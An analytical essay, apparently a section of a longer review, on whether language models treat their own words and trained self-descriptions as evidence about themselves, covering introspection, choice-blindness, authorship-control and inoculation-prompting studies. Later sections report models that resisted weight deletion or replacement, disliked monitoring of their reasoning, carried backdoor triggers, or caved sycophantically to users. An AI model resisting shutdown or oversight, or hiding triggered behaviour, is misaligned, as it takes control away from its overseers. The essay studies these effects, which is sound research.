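To find out whether an explanation affects a model's later actions because it is the model's account of itself, researchers need an authorship control. They give the model the same text labelled either as its own or as someone else's. If the remark about warranties has just as much effect when it is labelled as a shop assistant's, the effect doesn't depend on the remark being a self-narrative.

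Young's hints allow a rough comparison. The hint that the model had chosen an answer before was a form of false feedback, because no such conversation had taken place. Models switched about 11% of answers after this hint and about 34% after being told a professor's supposed opinion. These models evidently did not give special weight to what they had supposedly said. But the comparison does not properly control for authorship, because a professor's opinion is better evidence than a model's earlier answer. A fairer test would attribute the answer to another model of equal ability. It would also include the earlier answer in the conversation, because these models had only the user's claim that they had given it.

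Even if a model's own words had more effect, that would not prove the model treated them as evidence about itself. Training presumably rewards replies that fit the assistant's earlier ones, so a model might stay consistent with its words because they appear in the assistant's turns. The case for self-perception would be stronger if the remark about warranties also changed how the model described its priorities and what it chose when no customer was involved.

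### Whether models introspect or infer

Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether a language model has any more information about itself than Bem's observer would. Some think models have privileged access, meaning information about their own workings that an outsider with the same evidence lacks. Others think models infer what they are like from text.

One test uses temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. Iulia Comşa and Murray Shanahan had a model write a sentence about elephants and then judge whether its temperature was high or low. They counted a correct answer as a modest form of introspection if the setting had helped cause it. Song, Lederman and colleagues object in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) that a patient who reads his temperature off a thermometer is not introspecting. They told four models to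 write either a factual or a crazy sentence. Whatever the real setting, the models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence.

This resembles self-perception in which discounting fails. The instruction to write something crazy fully explains the crazy sentence, so the sentence is weak evidence about the temperature, but the models still drew a conclusion from it. The students who praised a dull task for a dollar may have overlooked the experimenter's pressure in a similar way.

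Song and colleagues also found that models judged their own temperature no better than other models did, but none did better than guessing, so an advantage had little chance to show. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, ran a more informative test. They identified causes of models' behaviour by editing the prompts. For example, the model Gemma misstated what a piece of code did in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only one of 30 after they renamed two parameters. They then trained two small models to predict which edits would change their own behaviour. Each model predicted its own behaviour no better than the other model did after training on the same data, so neither seems to have had information about itself that the other lacked.

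Other results point towards privileged access. Mayne and colleagues interpret the advantage of models' own explanations as evidence of it, and Felix Binder and colleagues had earlier found that models could learn to predict their own behaviour better than other models could predict it. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models are better at modelling themselves, but does not take this to show that they are aware of their own processing. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports that models trained to explain their behaviour came to describe it more accurately than their training examples did, because their behaviour had changed while the examples stayed fixed.

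Accurate reports may also have a recognisable cause inside the network. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained models to make decisions for fictitious characters according to hidden preferences. In models that reported these preferences accurately, deciding and reporting relied on more similar parts of the network than in models that did not. The result applies only to a restricted setting, but measuring this similarity offers a way to tell whether an explanation draws on what produced the decision.

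Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense, because a model must also represent its own internal states as internal states. They re-examined a test in which researchers alter a model's internal activity and ask whether it notices. The models often reported an alteration when they had only been prompted to be obsessed with something, so they may have detected only that something was unusual.

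The argument about self-narratives does not depend on whether models have inside information about themselves. A model that can only infer what it is like could still act on that inference, and it would resemble Bem's observer more than a model with inside information would. But it would have to apply the inference to itself. Zakharova points out that a model reading an odd sentence could reasonably conclude that a model's sampling temperature was high without knowing whether the temperature was its own.

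### Which subject the account describes

If a chatbot says "I put reliability first", "I" could refer to the model (the weights that serve many users at once), to that one conversation, or to the helpful assistant the model plays in it. Shanahan compares chatbots to actors playing a role. On this view, the assistant may have beliefs and preferences as a character in a play does, though the model itself has none. Zakharova adds that a fictional character's diary can be full of introspection without anyone having introspected.

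People's accounts of themselves also change, but each person has one body and one continuing memory connecting those accounts. Prestes (2026), in *Simulated Selfhood in LLMs*, repeatedly asked five models 21 questions about topics such as their identity and memory, giving them no record of their earlier answers. The models' self-descriptions were unstable, though usually less so at low temperatures. This is weak evidence about current chatbots, because the models were small and old and the preprint had not yet passed peer review.

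Researchers can test whether an account belongs to the conversation, the assistant or the model without deciding which of them, if any, is a real self. If it belongs to the conversation, its effect should disappear when someone deletes the text. If it belongs to the assistant, the effect should weaken when the same model plays a different character with the same text in view. If it belongs to the model, it should affect new conversations and perhaps other characters. Dennett's robot suggests that a story can have effects even if its hero is fictional, so the lack of a lasting subject would limit the reach of an account's influence without ruling that influence out.

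### Discomfort and imitation

Dissonance theory faces a more basic obstacle, because nobody has shown that language models feel discomfort when their outputs conflict. A model may have internal signals that favour consistency, as in the bomb example, but those signals need not involve any feeling. If a model changed its stated attitude after arguing against it, that change alone would not show that it was reducing dissonance.

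Self-perception and self-persuasion don't require discomfort, so either could still apply even if language models feel none. Researchers could also look for an internal signal that responds to inconsistency and test whether suppressing it stops the change in attitude. If it did, that would show that the signal plays the causal role Festinger gave to discomfort, but not whether the model feels anything.

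The other major objection is that models may be imitating their training text. That text includes accounts of the one-dollar experiment and many of its successors, so a model in a similar experiment may produce the result those accounts would lead a reader to expect. Even if its training text included no description of the experiment, the model has learned from the writing of many people who defend their choices and try to seem consistent. Zakharova describes a similar problem in research on machine consciousness, where models can pass a test by reproducing what people say about their experiences.

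Unfamiliar tasks help with the first kind of imitation, because the model cannot copy a published result, but they do little about the second. A better test uses cases where the textbooks and the best evidence disagree. Textbooks say that people change their attitudes more after freely choosing to write an essay, but the replication in 39 laboratories found that choice made no difference. A model that shows a large effect of choice therefore matches the textbooks better than the students in that replication.

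A model's stated reasons may have a real effect on what it does next, even if it is imitating a person who lives up to her stated reasons. An authorship control could detect this effect. But the model might be following a pattern it learned from human writing, so we would learn little from the result about why people act on their own accounts of themselves.

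## Whether models treat their own words as evidence about themselves

According to Bem's theory, students who write essays arguing for higher tuition fees may come to favor them slightly more because they treat their own essays as evidence of what they think. When a language model answers a question just after writing an essay, the full essay is still in its context window. The model might likewise infer its views from the essay, or the essay might influence its answer only as any other text would.

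### Essays for and against Putin

Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025), in *Kernels of Selfhood*, gave the induced-compliance task to GPT-4o, with Vladimir Putin as the topic. The model wrote one essay in each of 150 separate chats. A third of the essays praised Putin, a third criticised him, and the rest were about the normal distribution in statistics. The prompt said the model could freely choose which side to take, but that the researchers already had more essays on one side and needed the other.

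The researchers then announced an unrelated task. They asked the model to set the essay aside and give its "true perceptions" of Putin, in case it had inferred from a request for a flattering essay that the user liked him. It rated his leadership, effect on Russia, economic record and vision on seven-point scales. They ran the chats in sets of three, one for each kind of essay, and kept each set to a single account and day because the model's general opinion of Putin had varied across accounts and days in pilot tests.

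GPT-4o rated Putin much more favourably after praising him than after writing about statistics (d = 2.16), and much less favourably after criticising him (d = 1.80). Lehr and colleagues point out that these effects are far larger than those found in people. But Cohen's d may exaggerate the contrast. Students differ in their opinions of any politician, while these chats all came from one model, whose answers vary only from one run to the next. When answers vary so little, a modest movement on the scale can produce a very large d.

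The second study used 900 chats. Half the prompts offered a choice, as before, and the other half demanded a particular essay. The table gives the average ratings in standard deviations from the overall average.

| | Ordered to write the essay | Told it could choose |
|---|---|---|
| After praising Putin | 0.85 | 1.24 |
| After writing about statistics | −0.10 | 0.01 |
| After criticising Putin | −0.91 | −1.08 |
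| Gap between praise and criticism (d) | 3.23 | 4.18 |

Compared with the chats about statistics, offering a choice increased the effect of praising Putin by 0.29 and the effect of criticising him by 0.27. Without that comparison, choice seems to have mattered more for praise, because it also raised ratings in the statistics chats by about 0.1.

A favourable essay in the context window may make favourable text more likely to follow. Lehr and colleagues think the extra effect of choice counts against this as the whole explanation of their results. If it were, they argue, it should not matter whether the model had chosen to write the essay or had been told to. They also checked whether the model wrote better essays when it had a choice and was then swayed by its own better arguments. Another model, Claude 3.5, rated all 600 essays about Putin on four measures of quality and tone, and allowing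 for these ratings barely changed the effect of choice.

They conclude that GPT-4o has a "functional analog" of a human sense of self, meaning it behaves as if it had one, probably because it mimics people. They say their results do not suggest that it is conscious.

### What the choice effect can show

The offer of a choice was itself text in the context window, so a process that only responds to text can respond to the offer as well as to the essay. Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025) similarly argue in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that a choice effect can't rule out the context window as an explanation, because everything a model writes depends on it. They add that apparently irrelevant details of a prompt can change a model's output in extreme and unintuitive ways, and that explaining this doesn't require assuming the model has a sense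 of self.

A prompt that invites the model to choose and explains what would be useful is friendlier than a flat demand, so it may lead the model to continue in a more committed tone that carries over into the ratings. The check on essay quality makes this less likely, but only for the four aspects that Claude rated. GPT-4o may also have been imitating published accounts of such experiments.

The comparison with people is also weak. Lehr and colleagues treat sensitivity to choice as characteristic of human attitude change, citing among other evidence Pauer and colleagues' reanalysis of data from 39 laboratories. But the original analysis of those data found that students changed their attitudes about as much under orders as by choice. The choice effect that Lehr and colleagues regard as humanlike therefore doesn't match the human replication. Their result that best matches it is the large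 shift in chats without a choice, which they describe as untypical of people.

The pattern doesn't fit dissonance theory especially well either. An essay should cause dissonance only if it conflicts with what the writer already thinks. Choice strengthened the effects of praise and criticism about equally, and the model's existing view can hardly have conflicted with both, though a neutral view might conflict slightly with either. Self-perception theory fits better, since a person who freely praises or criticises someone learns something about their own opinion either way. Lehr and colleagues nevertheless changed "cognitive consistency" to "cognitive dissonance" in the title when they published the study in a journal.

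Language models do not always change their attitudes in experiments of this kind. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, Matyas, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) had Gemma 2 play characters in simulations of three classic experiments, including Festinger and Carlsmith's. Each character had its own personality and memories. When the model simply continued the story from those memories and the events so far, the characters' attitudes did not change in any of the experiments.

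The characters did change when the software had the model work through questions drawn from a psychological theory before each action. The version based on Festinger had the model look for conflicts among a character's attitudes, beliefs and behaviour and then resolve them, while the version based on Bem had the character answer three questions about itself. A third version used Elliot Aronson's theory, which limits dissonance to threats to people's view of themselves as moral or competent. All three reproduced the results found in people. Like Bem's own simulations, this shows that each process is enough to produce the pattern, but not which one people use. Matyas and colleagues also had to adjust the scenes by hand before the effects appeared reliably.

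These results are compatible with those for GPT-4o, because here a different model played invented characters, most of whom were doing something other than writing an essay. But they suggest that a model can learn from a great deal of human writing without automatically drawing conclusions about itself, or the character it is playing, from what it has just done.

### Changing the author of the essay

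Controlling for authorship is a more direct test than varying the choice. Suppose, hypothetically, that an essay praising Putin raises the model's rating by 1.2 points when the model wrote it. If the same essay raises it equally when the prompt attributes it to a stranger, authorship has no effect. If the stranger's essay raises the rating by only 0.8 points, the content accounts for 0.8 and authorship for the other 0.4. Lehr and colleagues' two studies cannot separate these effects because the model wrote the essay in every chat.

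In the preprint of *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, Cummins and colleagues varied who wrote the essays and report that favourable and unfavourable ones shifted GPT-4o's ratings regardless of the author. They take this to mean that the model is generally sensitive to what its prompt contains, not that it is responding to a conflict between its own essay and its opinion.

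This is good evidence that much of the shift isn't caused by self-perception or dissonance, since someone who reads a stranger's essay has done nothing they need to explain or reconcile with their own views. But Lehr and colleagues had already said that carry-over from the text might produce part of the shift, including in chats where the model had no choice. Their argument for a sense of self depends on the additional effect of choice, which could exist even if other people's essays also influence the model.

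In *Reply to Cummins et al*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) say that they had described mimicry all along and had never claimed that the model is sentient. They also present new data, which they say invalidate Cummins and colleagues' evidence. To support the idea of a self, such data would need to show that an essay has more effect when the model wrote it than when someone else did. Evidence that choice matters only when the model makes it would be even stronger support.

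Researchers could test the second point by giving the model another writer's essay, with a note saying that the writer had either volunteered to praise Putin or been ordered to. Bem's observer would use the note to judge the writer's opinion of Putin, not his own. If the note changed the model's ratings as much as the offer of a choice had, the choice effect would not depend on a self. The model might just be giving more weight to praise that seems sincere, which is reasonable whoever wrote it.

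### Sticking to an earlier answer

Any effect of authorship is easier to detect with a bare answer such as "b" than with an essay, whose arguments and tone can influence any reader.

Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, asked a small Google model, Gemma 3 12B, 2,000 two-choice questions about the latitude of places around the world. After Gemma's first answer, they gave it advice from a second model, along with that model's supposed accuracy, and then asked for a final answer. They had invented the second model, so they could make it agree, disagree or offer no opinion. In half of the conditions Gemma's first answer remained in the conversation, and in the other half they replaced it with "xx". Psychologists cannot make this comparison with people, because people remember what they have just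 said.

Gemma changed its answer 32.5% of the time when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% of the time when it was visible. When the adviser had no opinion, Gemma never changed a visible answer. When the adviser disagreed, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time with its answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Kumaran and colleagues calculated Gemma's confidence in its first answer from the probabilities it assigned to the two options. Seeing the answer raised this confidence by about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the answer contained no new information about the place.

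Gemma might have been copying the letter it saw without reconsidering the question. To check this, Kumaran and colleagues asked it which of two numbers was even, a question it could always answer correctly, and sometimes replaced its answer with the wrong one. It gave up these false answers 74.5% of the time and its real answers 8.8% of the time, so it was evidently not just copying. It still kept about a quarter of the false answers, even though the question was easy.

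In the authorship control, the researchers reused the latitude questions but told Gemma that the first answer had come from another model of similar size. Seeing the answer no longer made Gemma more likely to keep it. Gemma changed the answer 33.2% of the time when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden.

The new version of the prompt also described the other model's accuracy as unknown, while the original didn't mention Gemma's accuracy. This difference could matter, because a cautious reader might ignore an answer from a source of unknown quality. Elsewhere in the study, however, when Gemma's own answer was hidden and its confidence in it was below about 0.77, it usually deferred to an adviser that was supposed to be right only half the time, no better than chance. That makes the mention of unknown accuracy a less likely explanation, but a better control would state the same accuracy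 for both authors.

This result and the finding of Cummins and colleagues that essays shifted ratings regardless of who wrote them can both be true, though they seem to conflict. A page of praise for Putin may have such a large effect through its content that any extra effect of authorship is hard to see, whereas a single letter has almost no content. The experiments also used different models, which were asked for an opinion in one case and a fact in the other. To compare the results, researchers would have to run both tasks on the same model and estimate how much authorship adds in each.

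Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the model is driven to be consistent with itself, and that it treats its visible answer as a stand-in for the evidence that led to it. The second idea is close to Bem's, because the model would be using its own behavior to judge how sure to be. But its conclusion would be about the latitude of a town, not about itself. Similarly, a woman who finds a phone number in her own handwriting will probably trust it more than one in a stranger's, but this teaches her nothing about her tastes or character. To find self-perception in the full sense, researchers would need questions whose answers depend on what the model prefers.

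The preference for a visible answer also appeared in a larger version of Gemma 3 and in two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview, but seeing its own answer had little effect on GPT-4o when the adviser disagreed. When the adviser had no opinion, GPT-4o changed 35.2% of its hidden answers and only 0.7% of its visible ones. When the adviser disagreed, it changed 87.9% of hidden answers and 83.8% of visible ones.

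### Telling a model that it chose something else

An answer's place in a conversation indicates whether the model or the user gave it, and someone may also say whose it was. These conflict if a user tells a model that it chose A when its own reply was B. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, used this conflict to create a version of choice blindness for language models. The study is a single-author preprint that also includes an experiment with people.

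Developers often pay people to pick the better of two chatbot replies, then train models to produce the kind of reply people prefer. Wu had fifty people each compare twenty pairs of replies online. After some choices, a new page showed the reply they had selected and asked what made it better. Four times per person, the page instead showed the reply they had rejected, labeled as their choice. Participants objected to 9% of these swaps and missed or ignored the rest.

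Fewer of them clearly invented a reason, but in 21% of the swapped trials, people praised something found only in the reply they had rejected. One person chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised the "specific and accurate information" in the other reply, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet. In 34.5% of trials, people described the reply they had really chosen, so they may have been remembering their actual reasons. Another 35.5% of explanations, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to tell. Language models sorted the explanations by content, with some manual checking.

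Nine participants never objected to a swap but later described the trick in a questionnaire. Paid online workers have little reason to complain about a faulty page, so the 91% probably includes some people who saw the mistake and carried on.

Wu then tested fifteen models from eight developers, including DeepSeek-R1, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each model chose one reply from each of 200 pairs and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu congratulated it on preferring the reply it had rejected and asked it to say more. Nine models accepted this false account at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

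In one case from a pilot test, DeepSeek-V3 chose the second of two replies because that reply tried to move the conversation forward, and called the first unhelpful and repetitive. When it was then told that it had preferred the first, it described that reply as focused and clear and said that the second introduced a confusing tangent. Its original verdict was still in the conversation at that point.

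The nine models that nearly always objected were better than people at spotting a false claim about their choice, but this need not reflect greater self-knowledge. Their own words were a few lines further up, so they could have checked the claim against those words without any insight into how they had made the choice.

To test how much the models relied on this record, Wu had them state their choice in the first round without giving reasons. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false choice 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. This was an extreme case, though Wu's abstract describes it as a surge in blindness from near zero to over 50%. The increase was statistically significant in four of the fifteen models. One model accepted the false choice less often, and six continued to object almost every time.

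DeepSeek-R1 could still have read the letter it had chosen, but it seems to have relied on the paragraph of reasons, which contradicted the user much more conspicuously than a single letter did. Wu thinks the models that kept objecting reread the two replies. If so, they may have made the same judgement again and found that it did not match what the user said. Neither method requires a model to have any information about how it made the first choice.

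A model that accepts a false choice may also be deferring to the user, much as Moore and Haggard suspected that some people were being polite to the experimenter. Wu tested this by correctly stating what a model had chosen, then telling it that the other reply was much better and that it should reconsider. In the thirteen models for which this test ran properly, the median rate of giving in was 91.4%. Most of these models could therefore tell what they had chosen but readily abandoned it. Wu did not test whether accepting a false choice affected how a model later judged other pairs.

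Developers have since replaced most of the models in these experiments. The fifteen that Wu tested differed so much from one another that their results are a poor guide to how newer models would respond.

### A word put in the model's mouth

Researchers need to keep the visible conversation the same and change what happened inside the model to separate self-monitoring from reading back text. This is possible because a model produces patterns of internal activity as it processes each word, and its calculations for later words can draw on those patterns as well as the text. A model could therefore have some information about what it was about to say, in addition to the record of what it said.

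Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, tested whether models treat their own words as evidence about themselves in the 2025 experiments reported in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He asked a Claude model for a word in response to a sentence, but wrote the reply himself, using an unrelated word such as "bread". When he then asked the model whether it had meant to say that, it usually said the word was an accident.

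Lindsey then repeated the test with one change. He had identified a pattern of internal activity that corresponds to the idea of bread, and he added it to the model's activity before the word appeared. The model now tended to accept "bread" as what it had meant to say, and it could give a plausible reason for having said it, though the reason was false because Lindsey had chosen the word.

The written conversation was identical in both versions, so the model cannot have used the text alone to decide whether the word was its own. This is better evidence of self-monitoring than anything in Wu's experiment. Lindsey's experiment also resembles the card trick, except that Lindsey could alter the state that would normally have exposed the swap.

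A more modest interpretation is that the word may have seemed to fit the conversation because the idea of bread was already active, and the model may have judged it intentional for that reason, without consulting anything like a record of its intentions. The model would still have used information that Bem's observer lacks, but how well a word fits is an unreliable sign of who chose it.

A related test in the same study also gives reason for caution. Lindsey inserted a concept and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. Wu notes that even the best models detected the concept only about 20% of the time. Singh and colleagues suspect that in this kind of test, models detect only that something is unusual. Their objection does not directly explain why Claude accepted "bread", but a report about an internal state can evidently have a different cause from the one researchers intended.

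Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally performed best in Lindsey's experiments, and Anthropic has since released newer models. The inserted-word test measured only whether a model accepted the word and how it explained it. To test whether the explanation affects later choices, a researcher could remove the added activity once the model had explained why it said "bread", leave the explanation in the conversation, and then ask the model to choose between story topics. Other chats would contain the same explanation, attributed to another model. If Claude chose a story about a bakery more often when the explanation was attributed to itself, the invented reason would have influenced its choice because Claude treated it as an account of itself.

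## Whether self-descriptions learned in training change behaviour

People keep their beliefs about themselves from one day to the next without a reminder. Training is the closest equivalent in a language model, because its effects last beyond a single conversation.

The comparison is inexact because developers choose the training text, so the model has not invented its account of itself. It may also be unable to say where it learned that account. The model is more like the children whom adults called tidy than the shopper who explained her choice of stockings. Training a model on descriptions of itself might change how it behaves, and training it on behaviour might also change how it describes itself.

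### From behaviour to self-description

In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money in which the answer given was always the riskier option. The examples never described this tendency, but when asked about its attitude to risk, the model used words such as "bold". Other models learned to write code with security flaws, again from examples that did not mention the flaws, and afterwards said that their code was insecure.

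Some models in the study had a backdoor, meaning they behaved differently when the user's message contained a certain trigger. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) note in *Inoculation Prompting* that these models agreed that their behaviour depended in an unusual way on a feature of the message.

This looks like self-perception, since the models arrived at a description of themselves after learning only a behaviour. But a woman who decides that she likes a radio station can remember the mornings when she had it on, whereas a model asked about risk does not have its training examples in its context window. Its description might instead come from predicting which gamble it would take. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) found that changing the behaviour of models trained to predict themselves also changed their predictions, which fits this idea.

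A simpler explanation is that the behaviour and the description share a cause. Training might strengthen something in the network that favours boldness in general, so that the model both picks gambles and calls itself bold. Similarly, a fever makes people both flushed and thirsty, but they don't work out that they are thirsty from their flushed faces.

Later work shows that self-descriptions and behaviour usually change together. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) compares fifteen models, some in their original state, some after training that made them behave harmfully, and some after further training to correct this. As both explanations predict, the more harmfully a model behaved, the more harmful the intentions it reported (a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly).

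A model's self-description can also fail to match its behaviour. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) describes some models as "inverted-persona" because they gave harmful answers but identified themselves as the well-behaved one of two AI systems. So if self-description and behaviour have a shared cause, it does not always control both.

The shared cause seems to explain Betley's results better, because it doesn't require the model to observe or imagine anything. It also fits Atkinson and colleagues' finding that models that report their preferences accurately use more similar parts of the network for deciding and reporting. But nobody has ruled out inference from imagined choices.

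Betley's models had also just learned an unusually strong tendency. Ordinary self-descriptions contain much less information about the model giving them. *Strangers to Themselves* tested twelve models on nine kinds of behaviour, such as giving in to a user who wrongly objects. When models saw the exact test questions, their predictions of their own behaviour had an average correlation of 0.24 with what they did. When they answered about "capable AI agents in general", the correlation was 0.28. They seem to have been describing AI assistants as a group, except that they predicted less harmful behaviour from themselves than from AI agents in general.

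### From self-description to behaviour

Hao and Ho ran the closest test of whether a learned self-description changes behaviour. Models that had learned "I am my weights" more often rejected a plan to delete those weights. In fourteen of the twenty comparisons where a plan threatened something the model had not learned to identify with, the model resisted less than before training, so the training did not increase self-protection in general.

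In another scenario, a maintainer proposes to shut the model down, delete its weights and give its work to a substitute. Models trained to identify with their weights approved in 74% of cases when the substitute was an identical copy, but in 18% when it was an unrelated system. Models without this training approved in 47% and 58% of cases, respectively. The training therefore made models more willing to be replaced by a copy and less willing to be replaced by an unrelated system, as the belief "I am my weights" implies.

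Hao and Ho trained the same base models on five incompatible accounts of what "I" meant. If there was already a fact about this, most of the accounts must have been false, but perhaps there was no such fact until training created one. Either way, three of the accounts, based on weights, goals or preferences, contradicted what the models had said before. The untrained models identified an exact copy as themselves less than 1% of the time, compared with 70% to 83% after training on one of these three accounts.

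The experiment lacks a control for whether the statements are about the model itself. Researchers could train a model on the same statements about another system, such as "System R is its weights", and see whether it then objects to deleting System R's weights. If it objected just as often, it would be applying a general lesson about what counts as destruction rather than protecting itself.

Training a model to claim consciousness also changes the preferences it reports. In *When AI Says It Feels* (2026), Chua and colleagues found that models trained this way expressed sadness about being shut down, dislike of having their reasoning monitored and a wish for lasting memory, none of which appeared in the training text. The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in two models with publicly available weights. The models remained cooperative on practical tasks, so this is better evidence that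 one self-description leads to others than that it changes behaviour.

### Descriptions of AI systems in general

The text used to train models includes a lot about AI, such as novels about murderous computers and research on how AI might deceive people. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether such text makes a model behave as the text describes. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and varied only the material about AI.

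The researchers trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus millions of artificial documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced a difficult choice. In one model's documents the systems behaved well, and in the other's they behaved badly, for example by resisting shutdown or seeking power. Each of the four models then chose between a good and a bad action in thousands of written scenarios. These scenarios fell into two groups, and the artificial documents covered the situations in only one of them.

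| What the model read about AI | Bad choices, situations covered | Bad choices, situations not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had a large effect, even in situations the documents had not covered, and the effect persisted through the later training that turns a model into an assistant. When prompted to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on these examples chose badly in 9% of cases, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text.

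The evidence that training a model on descriptions of bad AI behaviour makes it behave badly is much weaker. The extra documents increased bad behaviour by only six percentage points, and not at all in the new situations. After assistant training, the model trained on these documents behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The filtering result is stronger, but removing 9% of the pretraining documents changes more than the model's exposure to text about AI misbehaviour.

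Tice and colleagues trained each model only once. The models chose between two written options, so the results concern which action a small model selects for an assistant. The documents explained why the AI had avoided the other action, and a model could have learned from these explanations which actions are good without drawing any conclusion about itself. People in self-persuasion experiments learn from arguments in the same way.

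One version of the experiment comes close to using a description that was false when the researchers introduced it. They took the finished model trained on ordinary text, which chose badly in 45% of the covered situations, and briefly trained it on documents in which AI systems behave well. Those documents were wrong about the model in almost half of those situations. After assistant training, it chose badly in 15.2% of cases, compared with 13.2% for a model trained on such documents throughout. The description had become more accurate, but it was about AI systems in general, not this model. That difference may matter less for a language model than for a person, if models describe themselves mainly by describing AI in general.

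Training text can change a model's behaviour even when it is not about the model, or about AI at all. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models to write stories about human characters, some of whom helped others. When the helpers in the stories became harmful after an insult, the assistant did the same. A model may simply learn how helpful characters behave, and then behave that way when it plays one.

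Some researchers deliberately invent descriptions of how models behave. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) generated documents claiming that language models write type hints (optional labels in computer code) only when AI researchers are evaluating them. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B on documents from a fictional world to make it habitually write a particular marker. But a model that adopts such a habit may not be acting on a view of itself, because a document about a marker can also teach the model to write it by example.

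### Why a change in self-description may not reach conduct

*The Personality Illusion*, by contrast, suggests that giving a model a character can change how it describes itself more than how it acts. Han and colleagues gave models an agreeable character, which was easy to detect from their questionnaire answers (a coefficient of 3.95) but not from how often they gave in to a user over moral dilemmas (0.03). Two other ways of writing the character gave broadly similar results, though the link with giving in was not always negligible. A self-controlled character also raised the models' ratings of their own self-control without reliably changing how many cards they turned over in a gambling game.

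These characters were in the prompt, so the results do not contradict the training experiments. A model can answer a questionnaire about agreeableness by repeating the words it has just read, but it has to apply those words to act agreeably in a dilemma. Hao and Ho's scenarios made applying a self-description easy, because each one mentioned the thing the model had learned to call "I".

Han and colleagues also compared six models before and after the training stage that makes them into assistants. This stage made the models describe themselves as more open and less neurotic, and it made most of their answers steadier. Yet the self-descriptions of such assistants predicted their behaviour poorly. This shows that training can produce a stable self-description with little connection to behaviour. It doesn't show that changing the description would have no effect, since the same training also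 taught the models how to behave.

### Explaining a behaviour during training

A training technique called inoculation prompting has an effect on language models that resembles discounting. Researchers use it to stop bad behaviour from spreading.

Models trained on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, sometimes begin to misbehave in unrelated ways, for example by praising Nazis. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Tan and colleagues reduced it by adding to every training example an instruction that asked for the bad behaviour, then removing the instruction when they tested the model.

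The simplest experiment used answers to maths problems in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these normally learns both habits. When each training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Models trained on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" still wrote insecure code, but hardly ever misbehaved on other tasks.

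The meaning of the instruction mattered. An instruction saying that the model's code often contains subtle errors reduced the misbehaviour, but a similarly worded one that did not mention errors had no such effect. Tan and colleagues suggest that the instruction works by "explaining away" the apparent malice in the examples, which makes the model less likely to change its behaviour in general.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) sets out this idea mathematically. Let p be the model's probability of giving a certain answer before training, and q the probability that the training calls for. Leaving constants aside, the push towards the answer is log(q ÷ p). As an invented example, suppose the model would write a piece of insecure code with probability 0.01, and q is 0.9. The push is log(90), about 4.5. If an instruction has already raised the model's probability to 0.6, the push is only log(1.5),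 about 0.4, because the instruction already produces most of the behaviour that the training calls for.

This closely resembles the calculation about the man who praised a dull task, where the observer learned almost nothing from well-paid praise. In both cases, behaviour that was likely anyway leads to little learning. But the observer is estimating the man's attitude, while the formula for the model describes how far its weights have to move and applies whether or not the model has any view of itself.

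The wording of the instructions also poses a problem for the comparison. Discounting requires an outside cause, but "You are a malicious, evil assistant" attributes the behaviour to the assistant's own character. If a model took this as a description of itself, self-perception theory would predict more malice, just as children who were told they were tidy became tidier. A defender of the comparison could reply that the model treats the sentence as an order to play a part, which would be an outside cause.

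### Learning when to misbehave

Another explanation is that the model learns to show the behaviour only when the instruction is present. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) explains that this can happen when every training example of the behaviour comes with the same instruction, because the training then gives no evidence that the behaviour should appear without it.

Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, tested this by replacing the instruction with irrelevant sentences, such as a fact about the rotation of Venus. In most of their seven setups, at least one irrelevant sentence also reduced some of the habits the models learned. The real instructions often also suppressed habits the researchers wanted to keep. When they reworded the instruction thousands of times, so that no fixed phrase could serve as a cue,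 the wanted habits often returned, but so did much of the unwanted behaviour.

Riché and Warncke conclude that this explains only part of the effect. That seems right, given how much the meaning of the instruction mattered in Tan's experiments. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, also found that an instruction worked better the more strongly it brought out a behaviour before training. However, the part that depends on meaning could come entirely from having less to learn, as in the formula, without any discounting.

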